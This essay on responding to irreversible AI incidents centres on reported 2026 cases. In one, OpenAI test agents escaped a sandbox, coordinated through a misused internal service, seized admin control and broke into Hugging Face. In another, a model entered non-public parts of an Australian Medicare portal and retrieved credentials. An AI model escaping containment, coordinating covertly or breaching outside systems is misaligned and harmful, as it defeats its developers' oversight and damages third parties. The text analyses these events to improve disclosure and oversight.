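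AI investigators have an advantage in testing. An investigator with the faulty weights can repeat the failure at will, while the NTSB has a single burnt wreck and must be careful with every test that damages it. The FAA grounded the DC-10 because its design was similar to the crashed plane's and inspecting the engine mounts properly could mean removing each engine. AI investigators can often test a model's derivatives directly once they have found them.

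## When should affected parties be told?

In 2026, OpenAI investigated for about four weeks before telling the Australian government that one of its models had broken into a health-statistics website. Equifax also delayed notice of its 2017 breach while it investigated. In a related case in July 2026, Hugging Face and then OpenAI went public while they were still investigating. The two 2026 cases suggest that a developer should tell an affected organisation as soon as it knows something the organisation can act on, and send the rest later.

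### A restored service and a missed warning

OpenAI tests how well its models can find and exploit security flaws. It runs these tests in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the models off the open internet, and switches off some safeguards to see what the models can do without them. In July 2026, agents in one such test, ExploitGym, got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the early signs to the spring.

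On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for its task used an internal service, meant only to supply software, to leave a note asking other agents for the file. Other agents began using the service as a message board, and by 26 May some had reached the internet through it. Around that time, an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access, but training and testing continued.

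On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

The agents overloaded the service, which went down late on 4 July. The next day, responders investigating an alert found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. The responders took it offline, preserved its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. OpenAI had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July, with the known holes closed, and resumed its security tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

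By the standards of an ordinary outage, the team responded well, restoring the service within about two days and keeping the evidence. But the main problem was that the agents had been willing to break into systems to finish their tasks, and rebuilding the service did not change that. OpenAI notes that the agents that started a new message board on 8 July had been through training while the first one was available. It does not claim that they learned the habit there, but restoring a service can't remove anything a model has learned from using it.

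The company also failed to share information internally. The responders on 27 June had identified the message board, but the leaders in charge of incident response were not aware of it, or of its significance, when the team rebuilt the service a week later. The outage prompted a firm response, which the agents' behaviour alone had not done. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals could have triggered a firm response sooner.

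### Two halves of one investigation

Between 11 and 13 July the agents entered parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and copied four private collections of code.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to the police before it knew who was behind it, according to Booth (2026) in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system of unstated origin. The company was still working out whether the attack had involved customers' data, and it promised to contact anyone affected.

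OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised a new alert about the research network. About five and a half hours later, responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs, but they still saw no connection with Hugging Face.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored outside OpenAI, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after an intrusion into its systems. While investigating that intrusion, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried out the attack, told Hugging Face the same day, and made a public statement on 21 July.

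Neither company could fully interpret its evidence alone. OpenAI knew which agents had misbehaved but not everywhere they had been, and Hugging Face could not identify the intruder, though it knew what the intruder had taken. A few credentials and a server name were enough to link the two companies' evidence, long before either had a complete explanation. Hugging Face's public notice probably helped, because OpenAI's staff already knew about an unexplained break-in when they found the credentials.

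By the end of July, OpenAI had found more affected organisations than it had reported in its first statement, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). It could add those later, but if it had completed the list before telling Hugging Face, Hugging Face would have spent that time looking for an attacker OpenAI could already name.

An earlier, vaguer notice might also have been useful. OpenAI's investigators later found that on 26 May agents had used access keys that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. If the team that saw the forbidden internet access in May had followed it up, OpenAI could have told Hugging Face which keys to cancel. That might not have prevented the July intrusion, since OpenAI has no evidence that the two events are connected and the agents found 14 other working keys on 10 July. But Hugging Face would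 have known that OpenAI's agents were a possible source of strange activity on its site.

### Changes to OpenAI's incident response

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company at first treated the episode mainly as a security matter because it involved a break-in. It later decided that the underlying problem was misalignment, meaning that the models pursued their tasks in ways their developer did not want. According to the technical report, such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, and several specialist teams may have to work together to recognise it.

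OpenAI is therefore adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its existing response plan. The protocol will list behaviours that staff must escalate, such as attempts to get around a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents, and set a response for each level of severity. It will also name the teams that must take part and specify who can pause a run, isolate a system, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve a restart.

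Under such rules, the 27 June alert should have gone to senior staff even though nothing had yet broken, and someone with the authority to refuse the 7 July restart would have had to approve it. But the protocol was still largely a plan when OpenAI described it, and its commitment on outside notice is weak because OpenAI promises to coordinate notices only "where appropriate".

In early September, OpenAI admitted that its agents had also taken over wiki sites to use as message boards, and said that such incidents called for more transparency (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). It also promised to publish a framework for reporting attacks by escaped agents (MLex, *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks*, 2026). By then, OpenAI had known for more than three weeks about a break-in at an Australian government website but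 had not told the government.

### The Medicare statistics portal

Medicare is Australia's national health insurance system. Services Australia, the agency responsible for it, runs a website where anyone can look up statistics about its use. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an unreleased model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure and, on 18 June, found a way into parts of the site that were not public.

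OpenAI discovered this only when it reviewed old training and test runs after the Hugging Face incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, shows that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company notified Services Australia on 10 September, at 2:42 a.m. Australian Eastern time, by e-mailing an address where members of the public can report security problems.

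The notice then moved slowly through the government:

- On 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived, staff found it during a daily check of the inbox.
- On 14 September, after a weekend, the agency's security team began to check whether the flaw was real and started work on closing it.
- On 15 September the team confirmed the flaw. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-security agency, on the same day.
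- Nine days after the e-mail arrived, news of it reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute.
- On 22 September Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details, although the e-mail had offered a briefing.

The Guardian reported the dates for the Signals Directorate and for the first request to OpenAI, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) summarises that reporting. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia).

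OpenAI's models had also used three other official sites in ways the company had not intended. OpenAI told the Victorian health department on 10 September, the New South Wales crime-statistics bureau on 18 September, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026). The institute was the last of the four agencies to hear from OpenAI, at about the time the story broke.

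OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the company had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but now thought it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained the choice of inbox to a parliamentary committee on 6 October. According to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, he said staff had seen a technical problem and looked for technical contacts. In retrospect, he thought they should have gone directly to government officials.

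Kwon told the committee OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the company now promises to notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly, and is reviewing agents' activity back to November 2025. At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards said his company would have told the government "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic had found no such access to Australian government sites, so that claim is untested.

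### Settled and unsettled facts

OpenAI and the government agree that the model got in without permission on 18 June, that OpenAI gave notice on 10 September, and that they have no evidence of access to anyone's medical records. For a while they seemed to disagree about whether the model had written files to the server. Albanese said on 24 September that it had, but Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's public account at the time did not confirm this.

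The e-mail of 10 September, which became public later, shows that OpenAI had already told Services Australia privately that the model had created a small file. But the e-mail differs on a more important point from the company's later statement, large parts of which appear in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026).

| | E-mail to Services Australia, 10 September | Public statement, 28 September |
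|---|---|---|
| Files written to the server | One small test file | "Files", with no number or size |
| Credentials | No evidence that the model accessed any | The model retrieved credentials |
| Patient records | No evidence of access | No access to individual records |

An agency that trusted the e-mail had little reason to change the passwords and keys on that server. OpenAI had spent four weeks trying to prepare a reliable account, but it was still wrong about the detail that required the fastest action. The agency would have been better informed if OpenAI had written in August that it did not yet know whether the model had taken credentials.

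OpenAI has not explained publicly what the credentials gave access to. It is also unsure whether the Victorian survey statistics should have been accessible, since that depends on the health agency's policies. The material OpenAI's agents downloaded from the Institute of Health and Welfare appears to have been public, and the agents tried and failed to get past that site's access controls. The Australian government has set up a task force to investigate.

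### Current legal deadlines

Several recent laws and codes set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. All of them let a developer file a first report before finishing its investigation, but they cover these two cases poorly.

| Rule | Recipient and deadline | Incomplete first report | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A national market regulator, within 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Expressly allowed | Not covered | Not covered |
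| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The EU's AI Office, within 5 days for a serious cyber-security breach | Allowed, with updates at least every four weeks | Probably covered | Doubtful |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A short statement is enough, and the developer can amend it | Arguable | Probably not covered |
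| New York's RAISE Act | A state office, within 72 hours | A short statement is enough | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems on the European market, such as software that screens job applicants. They must report a serious incident once they have established a link between it and their system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. They may send an incomplete report first and a full one later. They must also tell the regulator before they alter the system in a way that could make the cause harder to find. Under the Act as adopted, the article applies from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems. Neither incident would be covered whatever the date, because neither involved a high-risk system on the market.

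A separate article requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets fixed deadlines for these reports. A signatory must report a serious cyber-security breach within five days of learning, or reasonably suspecting, that its model played a role. It must then send updates until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

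The code probably applied to the Hugging Face attack. An unreleased model drove most of the attack, and the Act largely exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part. Under the code, OpenAI would have had until 25 July, four days after it told the public, to tell the AI Office. The code may not have applied in the Medicare case, because the model was internal and a regulator might not have considered the theft of aggregate statistics serious. If it did apply, the five-day deadline would have fallen on 17 August at the latest, more than three weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia.

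California's law has been in force since January 2026. Most of the events it defines as critical safety incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The definition closest to the Hugging Face case covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The ExploitGym agents got around OpenAI's controls while being tested on hacking skill rather than obedience, but lawyers could argue about whether they deceived anyone and how much the risk had risen. If OpenAI had recognised such an incident on 27 June, its report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the intrusion.

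New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its 72-hour limit is shorter than California's, but the amended Act largely follows California's definitions and so may leave out similar cases.

None of these rules requires a developer to notify an organisation whose systems its agent broke into. The reports go to public authorities, and a report to regulators in Brussels or Sacramento would not have reached Services Australia unless somebody passed it on. Data-breach laws do require notice to the people affected, but they usually put the duty on whoever holds the data and apply only to personal information. They are written on the assumption that the holder finds out first. In the Medicare case, the developer knew about the intrusion for four weeks while the holder did not, and the intrusion apparently exposed no personal records.

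New rules may close this gap. Kwon told the Australian committee that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. OpenAI has promised to set up a group of outside Australian experts, which is due to propose better reporting rules by the end of 2026. The government wants to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

### Recall and withdrawal in EU law

The AI Act also defines recall and withdrawal. A recall is any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it after the provider has made it available to deployers. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Runway's removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its official page was close to a withdrawal. Asking everyone who had downloaded the file to delete it would have been closer to a recall.

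Both definitions depend on what a measure aims to do, not on whether it succeeds, so a developer could carry out a recall, in the Act's sense, without a single copy going out of use. The Act's definition of deployers also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, such as a hobbyist with a copy at home. The two definitions refer to AI systems rather than bare models, although another article lets the Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to withdraw or recall it.

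Neither term covers what a system has already done. By 25 July OpenAI had locked away the weights of the research model behind the Hugging Face attack and stopped all use of it. No deployer had ever had the model, so this was not a recall, and it did not retrieve the code that the agents had copied. A legal duty to recall a model therefore does not replace a duty to tell the people affected by its actions.

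### Reasons to wait

Developers may have reason to delay a notice because it could be a false alarm. OpenAI's retrospective review covered billions of training and test runs, and a search that wide is likely to flag many harmless events. Each notice also creates work for the recipient. Services Australia's staff took from Friday afternoon until the following Tuesday, including a night of analysis, to confirm a flaw that did exist. If developers sent them many false warnings, the staff would probably start to treat real ones as less urgent.

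This is a good argument for a threshold, such as the "reasonable likelihood" in Article 73. It doesn't justify OpenAI's delay after 12 August, when its security team had already documented the incident. The threshold can also depend on the remedy, as it did for Medtronic. A developer needs much less evidence to suggest changing a password than to suggest shutting down a public service.

Lawyers have other reasons for caution. Unauthorised access to a computer can be a crime, and an early notice may become evidence against the company that sent it. If the notice contains a mistake, the company may also be accused of misleading the government. OpenAI brought in outside lawyers after the Hugging Face attack but still told Hugging Face on the day it found the link.

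Delaying notice carries its own risks. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Albanese publicly criticised OpenAI for giving notice nearly three months after the breach. But Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that he called the company constructive and open in its dealings with the government after the breach became public. Lawmakers can reduce the legal risk of giving notice early. For example, California exempts incident reports from its public-records law. A legislature could also stop courts from treating prompt notice as an admission of fault, while leaving the company liable for the incident.

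A notice can also help attackers, because it may reveal a weakness that nobody has fixed. If OpenAI had announced in August that a particular government website would carry out a stranger's instructions, other people could have tried it. That risk is a reason to keep the notice private, but not to withhold it from Services Australia, the only body that could close the hole. For four weeks, OpenAI knew about the flaw while the agency could do nothing about it. OpenAI had handled a similar problem much better in July, when it told the software company JFrog about a flaw in its product a day after responders found that agents had taken over the internal service.

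OpenAI's reason for waiting was closest to the worry that early notices are too vague to use. That worry is sometimes justified, because a message that an unnamed system may have had a problem at some point in the summer would only have caused alarm. But a notice can be useful long before it is complete. Services Australia needed to know which website the model had entered, when, and roughly how, without needing to know why the model had behaved that way or which other agencies were involved.

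### Notice in stages

A developer can meet most of these objections by giving notice in stages and keeping the early ones confidential:

1. As soon as the developer has good reason to think that its model has affected an organisation, it contacts that organisation privately. It identifies the system and the time, separates what it knows from what it has not checked, suggests what to do now, and gives the name of someone to call.
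2. It sends updates on fixed dates, even if it has little to add, and marks corrections clearly so that the recipient does not have to compare two long documents.
3. It tells the public once the organisation has closed the hole, once people need to protect themselves, or on a date set in the first notice, whichever comes first.
4. It publishes the full explanation when it has one.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI could have sent the first message on 13 August, assuming that its record of the incident already identified the website. The message could have said that a model had entered the statistics portal on 18 June and read internal files, and that OpenAI was still checking whether it had taken credentials. It could have asked the agency to save its logs, change the credentials on that server and call a named engineer. The agency could have begun work a month earlier, knowing what was still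 uncertain.

The developer must also make sure somebody has read the message. OpenAI's e-mail sat in an inbox for a day and a half, and then took more than a week to reach the officials who coordinate the national response. A developer can ask for confirmation, as Medtronic's sales staff did with doctors, and telephone if none arrives. It can also send the notice to the national cyber-security agency, which may be better at judging its urgency. Governments can help by publishing a contact for such incidents and staffing it at all hours.

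Confidential notice can turn into concealment, because a developer and an agency that share an embarrassing secret may both prefer to keep it. The tabled documents show that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Two weeks of silence probably harmed nobody, because the model apparently took no personal records. If it had taken medical files, patients would have needed to know much sooner. A publication date in the first notice limits the secrecy, but an agency might ask to postpone it, and a developer that wants the agency's goodwill may find it hard to refuse.

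A developer can't give private notice if it doesn't know whom to tell, so the publisher of an open-weight model has to warn the public instead. Agents that move across the internet can cause the same problem on a smaller scale, because a communally edited wiki or an abandoned website may have no obvious person in charge.

Staged notice also begins only when somebody recognises something to report. OpenAI's e-mail came 84 days after the Medicare intrusion. The company took about 55 of those days to record the incident, so even notice on the day it did so would have left Services Australia unaware for almost eight weeks. Hugging Face had an unidentified intruder for up to nine days for a similar reason. On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff could see agents leaving each other messages in a service meant for something else, but they treated the run as safe to continue.

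## What should investigators do first when recovery is impossible?

When rollback is impossible, part of the investigation has to come before the repair. Rollback lets a team stop harm without understanding it. An engineer who reverts last night's release doesn't need to know which line was wrong. Without rollback, every useful step requires some knowledge of the incident. A developer can't warn people about a faulty model without knowing which files have the fault, and an operator can't reclaim an agent's payments without a list of them.

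Investigators should do only a small part of the diagnosis before warning the public, because people stay exposed while the team looks for answers, but that part has to be fairly reliable. Mace wants emergency tools that staff will use "at the slightest suspicion they might help". That is good advice for a rollback, since the team can restore the new version an hour later. But a developer can't take back a public warning, and if it warns about the wrong model, fewer people may listen when it names the right one.

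A version of this idea appears in computer-security guidance that NIST published in 2012 and has since replaced. NIST sorted incidents into four classes by how hard recovery would be. For those that were "not recoverable", such as the theft and public posting of data, its instruction was to "launch investigation". NIST advised against a long response to such incidents unless the work would prevent a repeat. It suggested handing part of the job to a more senior team, which would plan prevention and alert the people whose data had been stolen.

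### What a team needs to know early

Epidemiologists often have to act on an outbreak before they can explain it. *Investigating an Outbreak*, a training lesson from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, calls for "quick and clean" investigations. An older edition says that investigators who don't know the source of an illness or how it reaches people should concentrate on finding out, because they can't yet design useful controls. Once they know both, control becomes a top priority, even if nobody has identified the germ or poison responsible. Identifying it is just as important, but that work can continue at the same time.

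The lesson's example is an outbreak in 1989 of a previously unknown illness with severe muscle pain. A doctor in New Mexico telephoned a consultant in Minnesota, and they realised that they had seen three such patients between them, all of whom took L-tryptophan, a dietary supplement. Once investigators had confirmed the link, the supplement came off the market and officials warned people not to take any they had at home. Officials needed much longer to identify the contaminant responsible, which came from production changes at a single factory, according to another CDC training text. People who had the supplement at home did not need to know the contaminant or its source to protect themselves.

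For an AI system, the source is the faulty version or action, and the route is the way its output reaches and harms people. A team needs to identify both early. It also needs to know roughly who has the model or relied on it, what they can do, and whether the harm is continuing. The team can usually find out later why training produced the fault, who approved the release, and exactly how many people it harmed.

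The team does need to know early where the fault entered, even if it can't yet say why. In the earlier example of a model that recommends twice the safe children's dose of a painkiller, the error might have come from the base model or from a hobbyist's compression of it. If it came from the base, the warning has to cover every untested derivative. If it came from the compression, the same warning would alarm many people whose copies are sound.

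In *Defining Field Epidemiology*, Goodman, Buehler and Mott write that field investigators have to consider when their findings are sufficient for action, or else take a first step that they can modify later. They describe a large outbreak of *E. coli* disease at Crater Lake National Park in 1975, when officials delayed control measures by one day to get more definitive data. The delay led to a congressional hearing and accusations of a cover-up. A team can leave an open question for later if no likely answer would change what somebody should do this week.

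### An order of work

The order below combines practice from several fields. Good evidence supports some of the steps, but the sequence as a whole is a judgement.

| Step | When it starts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop what can still be stopped | At once | Evidence from outages and accidents; how much to shut down is a judgement |
| 2. Preserve evidence | At once, alongside step 1 | Long-standing practice in security and aviation |
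| 3. Test whether the loss is really irreversible | Within hours, alongside step 4 | Evidence from a few cases, such as the two deleted databases |
| 4. Trace exposure | Within hours, and continues throughout | Evidence from Log4j, heart implants and Michigan's fraud findings |
| 5. Warn with partial facts | As soon as step 4 finds somebody who can act | Evidence that delay leaves people exposed; the threshold is a judgement |
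| 6. Reduce the harm that remaining copies can do | With the first warning | Mostly judgement, since few people have measured the effect |
| 7. Find enough of the cause to repair the fault and check similar systems | At once, with a few people | Evidence from aviation; "enough" is a judgement |
| 8. Complete the causal account, redress and long-term monitoring | Redress as soon as the team identifies a harmed person; the rest after step 7 | Evidence that late redress leaves losses unrepaired; how long to monitor is a judgement |

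Investigators should first stop the incident from growing, because each further payment, download or bad answer adds to what nobody can undo. An operator can revoke an agent's keys, pause a rollout or take down the official download, and should roll back whatever is still reversible. O'Brien and colleagues cite the cord that let any worker halt Toyota's production line as a model for sharing the authority to shut down an AI system.

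Stopping can also cause damage. *Lessons Learned from Two Decades of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, describes a 15-minute YouTube outage in 2016 during which engineers tried a risky way of shedding load and caused a chain of further failures. The paper concludes that the risk of a mitigation should match the severity of the outage. In 2012, NIST gave the example of a malicious program that regularly contacts another machine and wipes the disk if the contact fails, as it does when responders disconnect the computer.

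NIST's 2012 checklist put preserving evidence before containment and noted that an early system snapshot may help more than almost any other step at that stage. For AI incidents, the order should depend on how fast the harm is happening. If an agent is sending a payment every few seconds, the operator should cut it off and then copy the logs. If a published model gives a wrong dose a few times an hour across the world, taking ten minutes to save the exact weights, settings and system prompt first adds little harm. In both cases, someone should suspend automatic deletion on the first day.

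While others trace exposure, one or two people can test whether the loss is permanent. They should ask whoever runs the storage, since an agent's own report is weak evidence. They should work quickly because some hosts keep deleted data for only a day or two. Under current NIST guidance, responders should check a backup for corruption and signs of intrusion before restoring it. They should try the restore on a spare system first, so that a failed attempt doesn't destroy the only good copy.

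Investigators tracing a fault need to define what counts as affected. CDC says investigators often start with a loose definition that sorts cases into confirmed, probable and possible, then tighten it when they test explanations. A developer could classify a derivative as possible if its page lists the faulty model as its parent, probable if its weights are also close to the parent's, and confirmed if it gives the wrong dose in a test. The developer should warn the owners of all three kinds of derivative, but include only confirmed derivatives in a study of the cause.

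CDC also warns against building the suspected cause into the definition. If investigators count only wrong doses from version 3, they cannot discover that version 2 gave them too. NIST similarly notes that a superficial search may lead a team to underestimate an incident while it continues on systems nobody checked.

As with Medtronic's heart leads, how much evidence a team needs before issuing a warning depends on what it asks people to do. Giving up a supplement for a month does most people little harm, so three patients and a quick follow-up could justify the advice. The first message can be short if further ones follow. For example, OpenAI (2026) published dated updates on the Hugging Face attack in July before it had finished its technical report.

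Some people will keep using their copies whatever the warning says. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that users can easily switch off safeguards released with open weights, but that these safeguards still help against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and that other developers can build them into their products. A filter for dosing questions would therefore be worth releasing within days, since most people who run the dosing model don't want to poison a child. The filter wouldn't stop users who want harmful output, so the team also has to protect their likely victims.

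O'Brien and colleagues consider a case in which a user has already obtained the design of a dangerous pathogen from a model and shared it. Containment has failed for that design, but they argue that the developer should still fix the model, because the next user might ask for another. They also want the developer to tell other companies whose models might have the same weakness. To do that, investigators must understand the cause well enough to predict which models have the fault. If they can produce the fault at will, remove it, and make correct predictions about a few models they haven't tested, they probably know enough to repair and check models, even though they may still be far from knowing why the error got into the training data.

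A few people should start working on the cause on the first day, since a repair may take weeks. Google recommends a similar division of labour in its guidance on recovering from complex security incidents, which includes appointing a remediation lead to plan the recovery during the investigation and keep the two consistent.

Redress comes last in the table only because most of it takes the longest, but some of it can be done early. For example, a bank that finds one wrongly refused loan on the third day can reverse that decision the same afternoon.

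### A worked example

Suppose people are using 50,000 copies of the dosing model, and these lead to 50 wrong doses a day. On day 2 the developer can warn people not to use the model for medicines, and enough of them listen to cut wrong doses by 60%. On day 30 it can publish a complete explanation with a tested repair, which brings the reduction to 80%. These figures are invented.

The copies therefore cause 50 harms a day at first, 20 a day after the warning and 10 a day after the explanation.

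| Response | Calculation for 180 days | Harms in 180 days | Harms in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 × 50 | 9,000 | 4,500 |
| Early warning only | (2 × 50) + (178 × 20) | 3,660 | 1,860 |
| Late explanation only | (30 × 50) + (150 × 10) | 3,000 | 2,100 |
| Both | (2 × 50) + (28 × 20) + (150 × 10) | 2,160 | 1,260 |

Over 180 days the explanation alone does better than the warning alone, because the stronger remedy has 150 days to work. Over 90 days the warning does better, and at 114 days the two are equal, with 2,340 harms each. A developer that could do only one would have to guess how long people will keep using the copies, which is hard to know for a published model.

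The team can both send an early warning and explain the cause. Doing both prevents 840 more harms than the explanation alone (30 a day for 28 days), whether measured over 90 days or 180. It also prevents 1,500 more harms than the warning alone over 180 days. The example therefore doesn't justify neglecting the cause once a warning has been sent.

These results assume that the early warning doesn't weaken the later explanation. Suppose the warning gets a detail wrong, such as which other models have the fault, so some people ignore the second message. The explanation then brings the reduction to only 70%, and the copies cause 15 harms a day from day 30. The 180-day total for sending both messages becomes 100 + 560 + 2,250, or 2,910. The early warning still prevents 90 harms, down from 840. If the final reduction were below about 69%, the developer would have done better to stay silent until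 day 30. The team should therefore include only what it is fairly sure of in the first warning, and say plainly what it hasn't checked.

### Measuring the response

Time to restore can't measure a response that restores nothing. Four other measures fit better, though each has a weakness.

| Measure | What to count | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first warning | Days from the start of the harm, and from its discovery, to a message that people can act on | A team can improve the figure with a vague message |
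| Share of holders reached | People or organisations that confirm receipt, divided by the estimated total | Nobody knows the total for a published model |
| Share of copies corrected | Copies that their owners have repaired, replaced or switched off | An idle copy counts as much as a busy one |
| Harm after warning | Harms from the first warning onwards | Reports may rise because people have learned what to look for |

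In the example, the developer that does both issues its first warning two days after discovery, and 2,060 of the 2,160 harms come after that warning. The harm count is useful because it is uncomfortable, since a developer that reported only its two-day response would look excellent.

The share of copies corrected can also differ from the share of harm prevented. Suppose 5,000 of the 50,000 copies run inside busy apps and cause 40 of the 50 daily harms. Correcting those 5,000 would fix only 10% of the copies but prevent 80% of the harm. If the developer reaches everybody except the app makers, it can report that it has corrected 90% of the copies while 80% of the harm continues. If the team has any idea which copies people use most, it should start with those.

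Averages of these measures would mislead as well. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič tested whether changes in average recovery time are a sound basis for decisions, using a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times on randomly drawn data. FireHydrant's *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?* quotes the results for three companies. The simulated improvement always shortened incidents, yet the average recovery time got worse in 38%, 40% and 20% of the simulations, so a manager who trusted it might have cancelled a tool that worked. The average improved by at least 15 minutes in only 49%, 50% and 64% of the simulations.

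*The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (Nash, 2022) uses records of 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents from three companies. The average incident length was least misleading at the company with the most incidents, but even there it showed the wrong direction of change in a fifth of the simulations. Incident lengths vary widely, so a few long incidents can hide a real improvement in the rest.

An AI developer will hopefully have far fewer irreversible incidents to average. If it sends its first warning after one day in four incidents and after 56 days in a fifth, the average is 12 days, though none of the warnings took about that long. If the next year happens to have no slow case, the average drops to one day even though nobody has improved anything. Publishing the dates and estimated daily harm for each incident would be more informative.

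Nash recommends looking for themes across incidents and recording how many people, teams and tools each one involved. The difference between the first and final estimates of the impact, a measure from NIST's 2012 guidance, also suits incidents of this kind. A team that repeatedly underestimates the impact at first is probably tracing too narrowly. Bonuses should not depend on any of these figures because, as FireHydrant warns, staff may misreport a metric that affects their pay.

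### When the incident can close

NIST's 2012 guidance recommended a "lessons learned" meeting within several days of an incident's end. If some copies of a faulty model will run for years, the incident may never end, and a team that waits for it to end may never hold the meeting. Investigators would do better to schedule the first review in advance, perhaps for 30 days after the first warning.

The incident can reasonably close when four things are true:

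- The developer has told everybody it can find with reasonable effort, and has checked with a sample of them whether they acted.
- People with a claim to redress have received it or know how to ask for it.
- Somebody has tested the similar systems and dealt with those that share the fault.
- The harm has stopped, or it has levelled off and no available measure would reduce it enough to justify the effort.

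Closing an incident in the last of these circumstances means handing the problem to someone who will monitor it. CDC has added a similar step to its lesson on outbreak investigation. The older edition lists ten steps and goes straight from control measures to communicating the findings, while the newer one lists thirteen and puts surveillance between them. Whoever monitors a model needs a budget, a place where people can report new cases, and a written condition for reopening the incident, such as a rise in reports or the fault appearing in a new family of derivatives.

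In the worked example, ten children a day are still getting the wrong dose on day 30, so the developer can't close the incident just because it has published its explanation. The developer might ask the makers of the largest apps to block dosing questions, or ask pharmacists to warn parents. If the rate then falls to one child a month and stays there, the developer could defend closing the incident, though the parents of children who are still affected may disagree.

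### Near misses before an irreversible step

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. Some near misses happen just before an irreversible step, such as publishing model weights or letting an agent act on live data. These deserve a full investigation if luck prevented the harm, because developers can't count on the same luck at the next release.

Walcer and colleagues describe how Google narrowly avoided a major outage when an engineer who had submitted a bad change unplugged their own desktop computer before the change could spread. An investigator would want to know why unplugging the computer was the only remaining way to stop the change, and what would have happened if the engineer had been away from their desk.

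Nash's slides include a longer case, from the software company GitLab in 2019. An engineer noticed that a test database could not reconnect to Consul, a tool that helps programs on a network find each other. The team discovered that a security certificate had expired and somebody had lost the key needed to renew it. The live site was still working only because its existing connections had stayed open. Any interruption would have made the servers refuse every new connection, and every available repair required a risky restart of everything at once. The team had time to plan that restart because it had found the fault before any user did.

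Near misses are also easier to discuss. Nash quotes Fred Hebert, an engineer at Honeycomb, who considers them generally a better use of a team's time because nobody has to deal with the consequences and the blame. Before a release, the developer also controls the schedule and can postpone publication for two weeks while it investigates. That delay is usually a small loss compared with a flaw it can never recall.

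The objection to investigating near misses is that there are so many. Goodman and colleagues note that field investigations take up staff time, displace other work and burden the people under investigation, and that more sensitive detection produces more alerts about harmless events. They describe a case from 1983 in which investigators put extraordinary effort into a cluster of diarrhoea cases, traced a drug-resistant germ through hamburgers to a particular herd of cattle, and helped clarify how antibiotics on farms lead to resistant infections in people. But they add that such discoveries are unusual, and that most investigations find familiar germs spreading in familiar ways.

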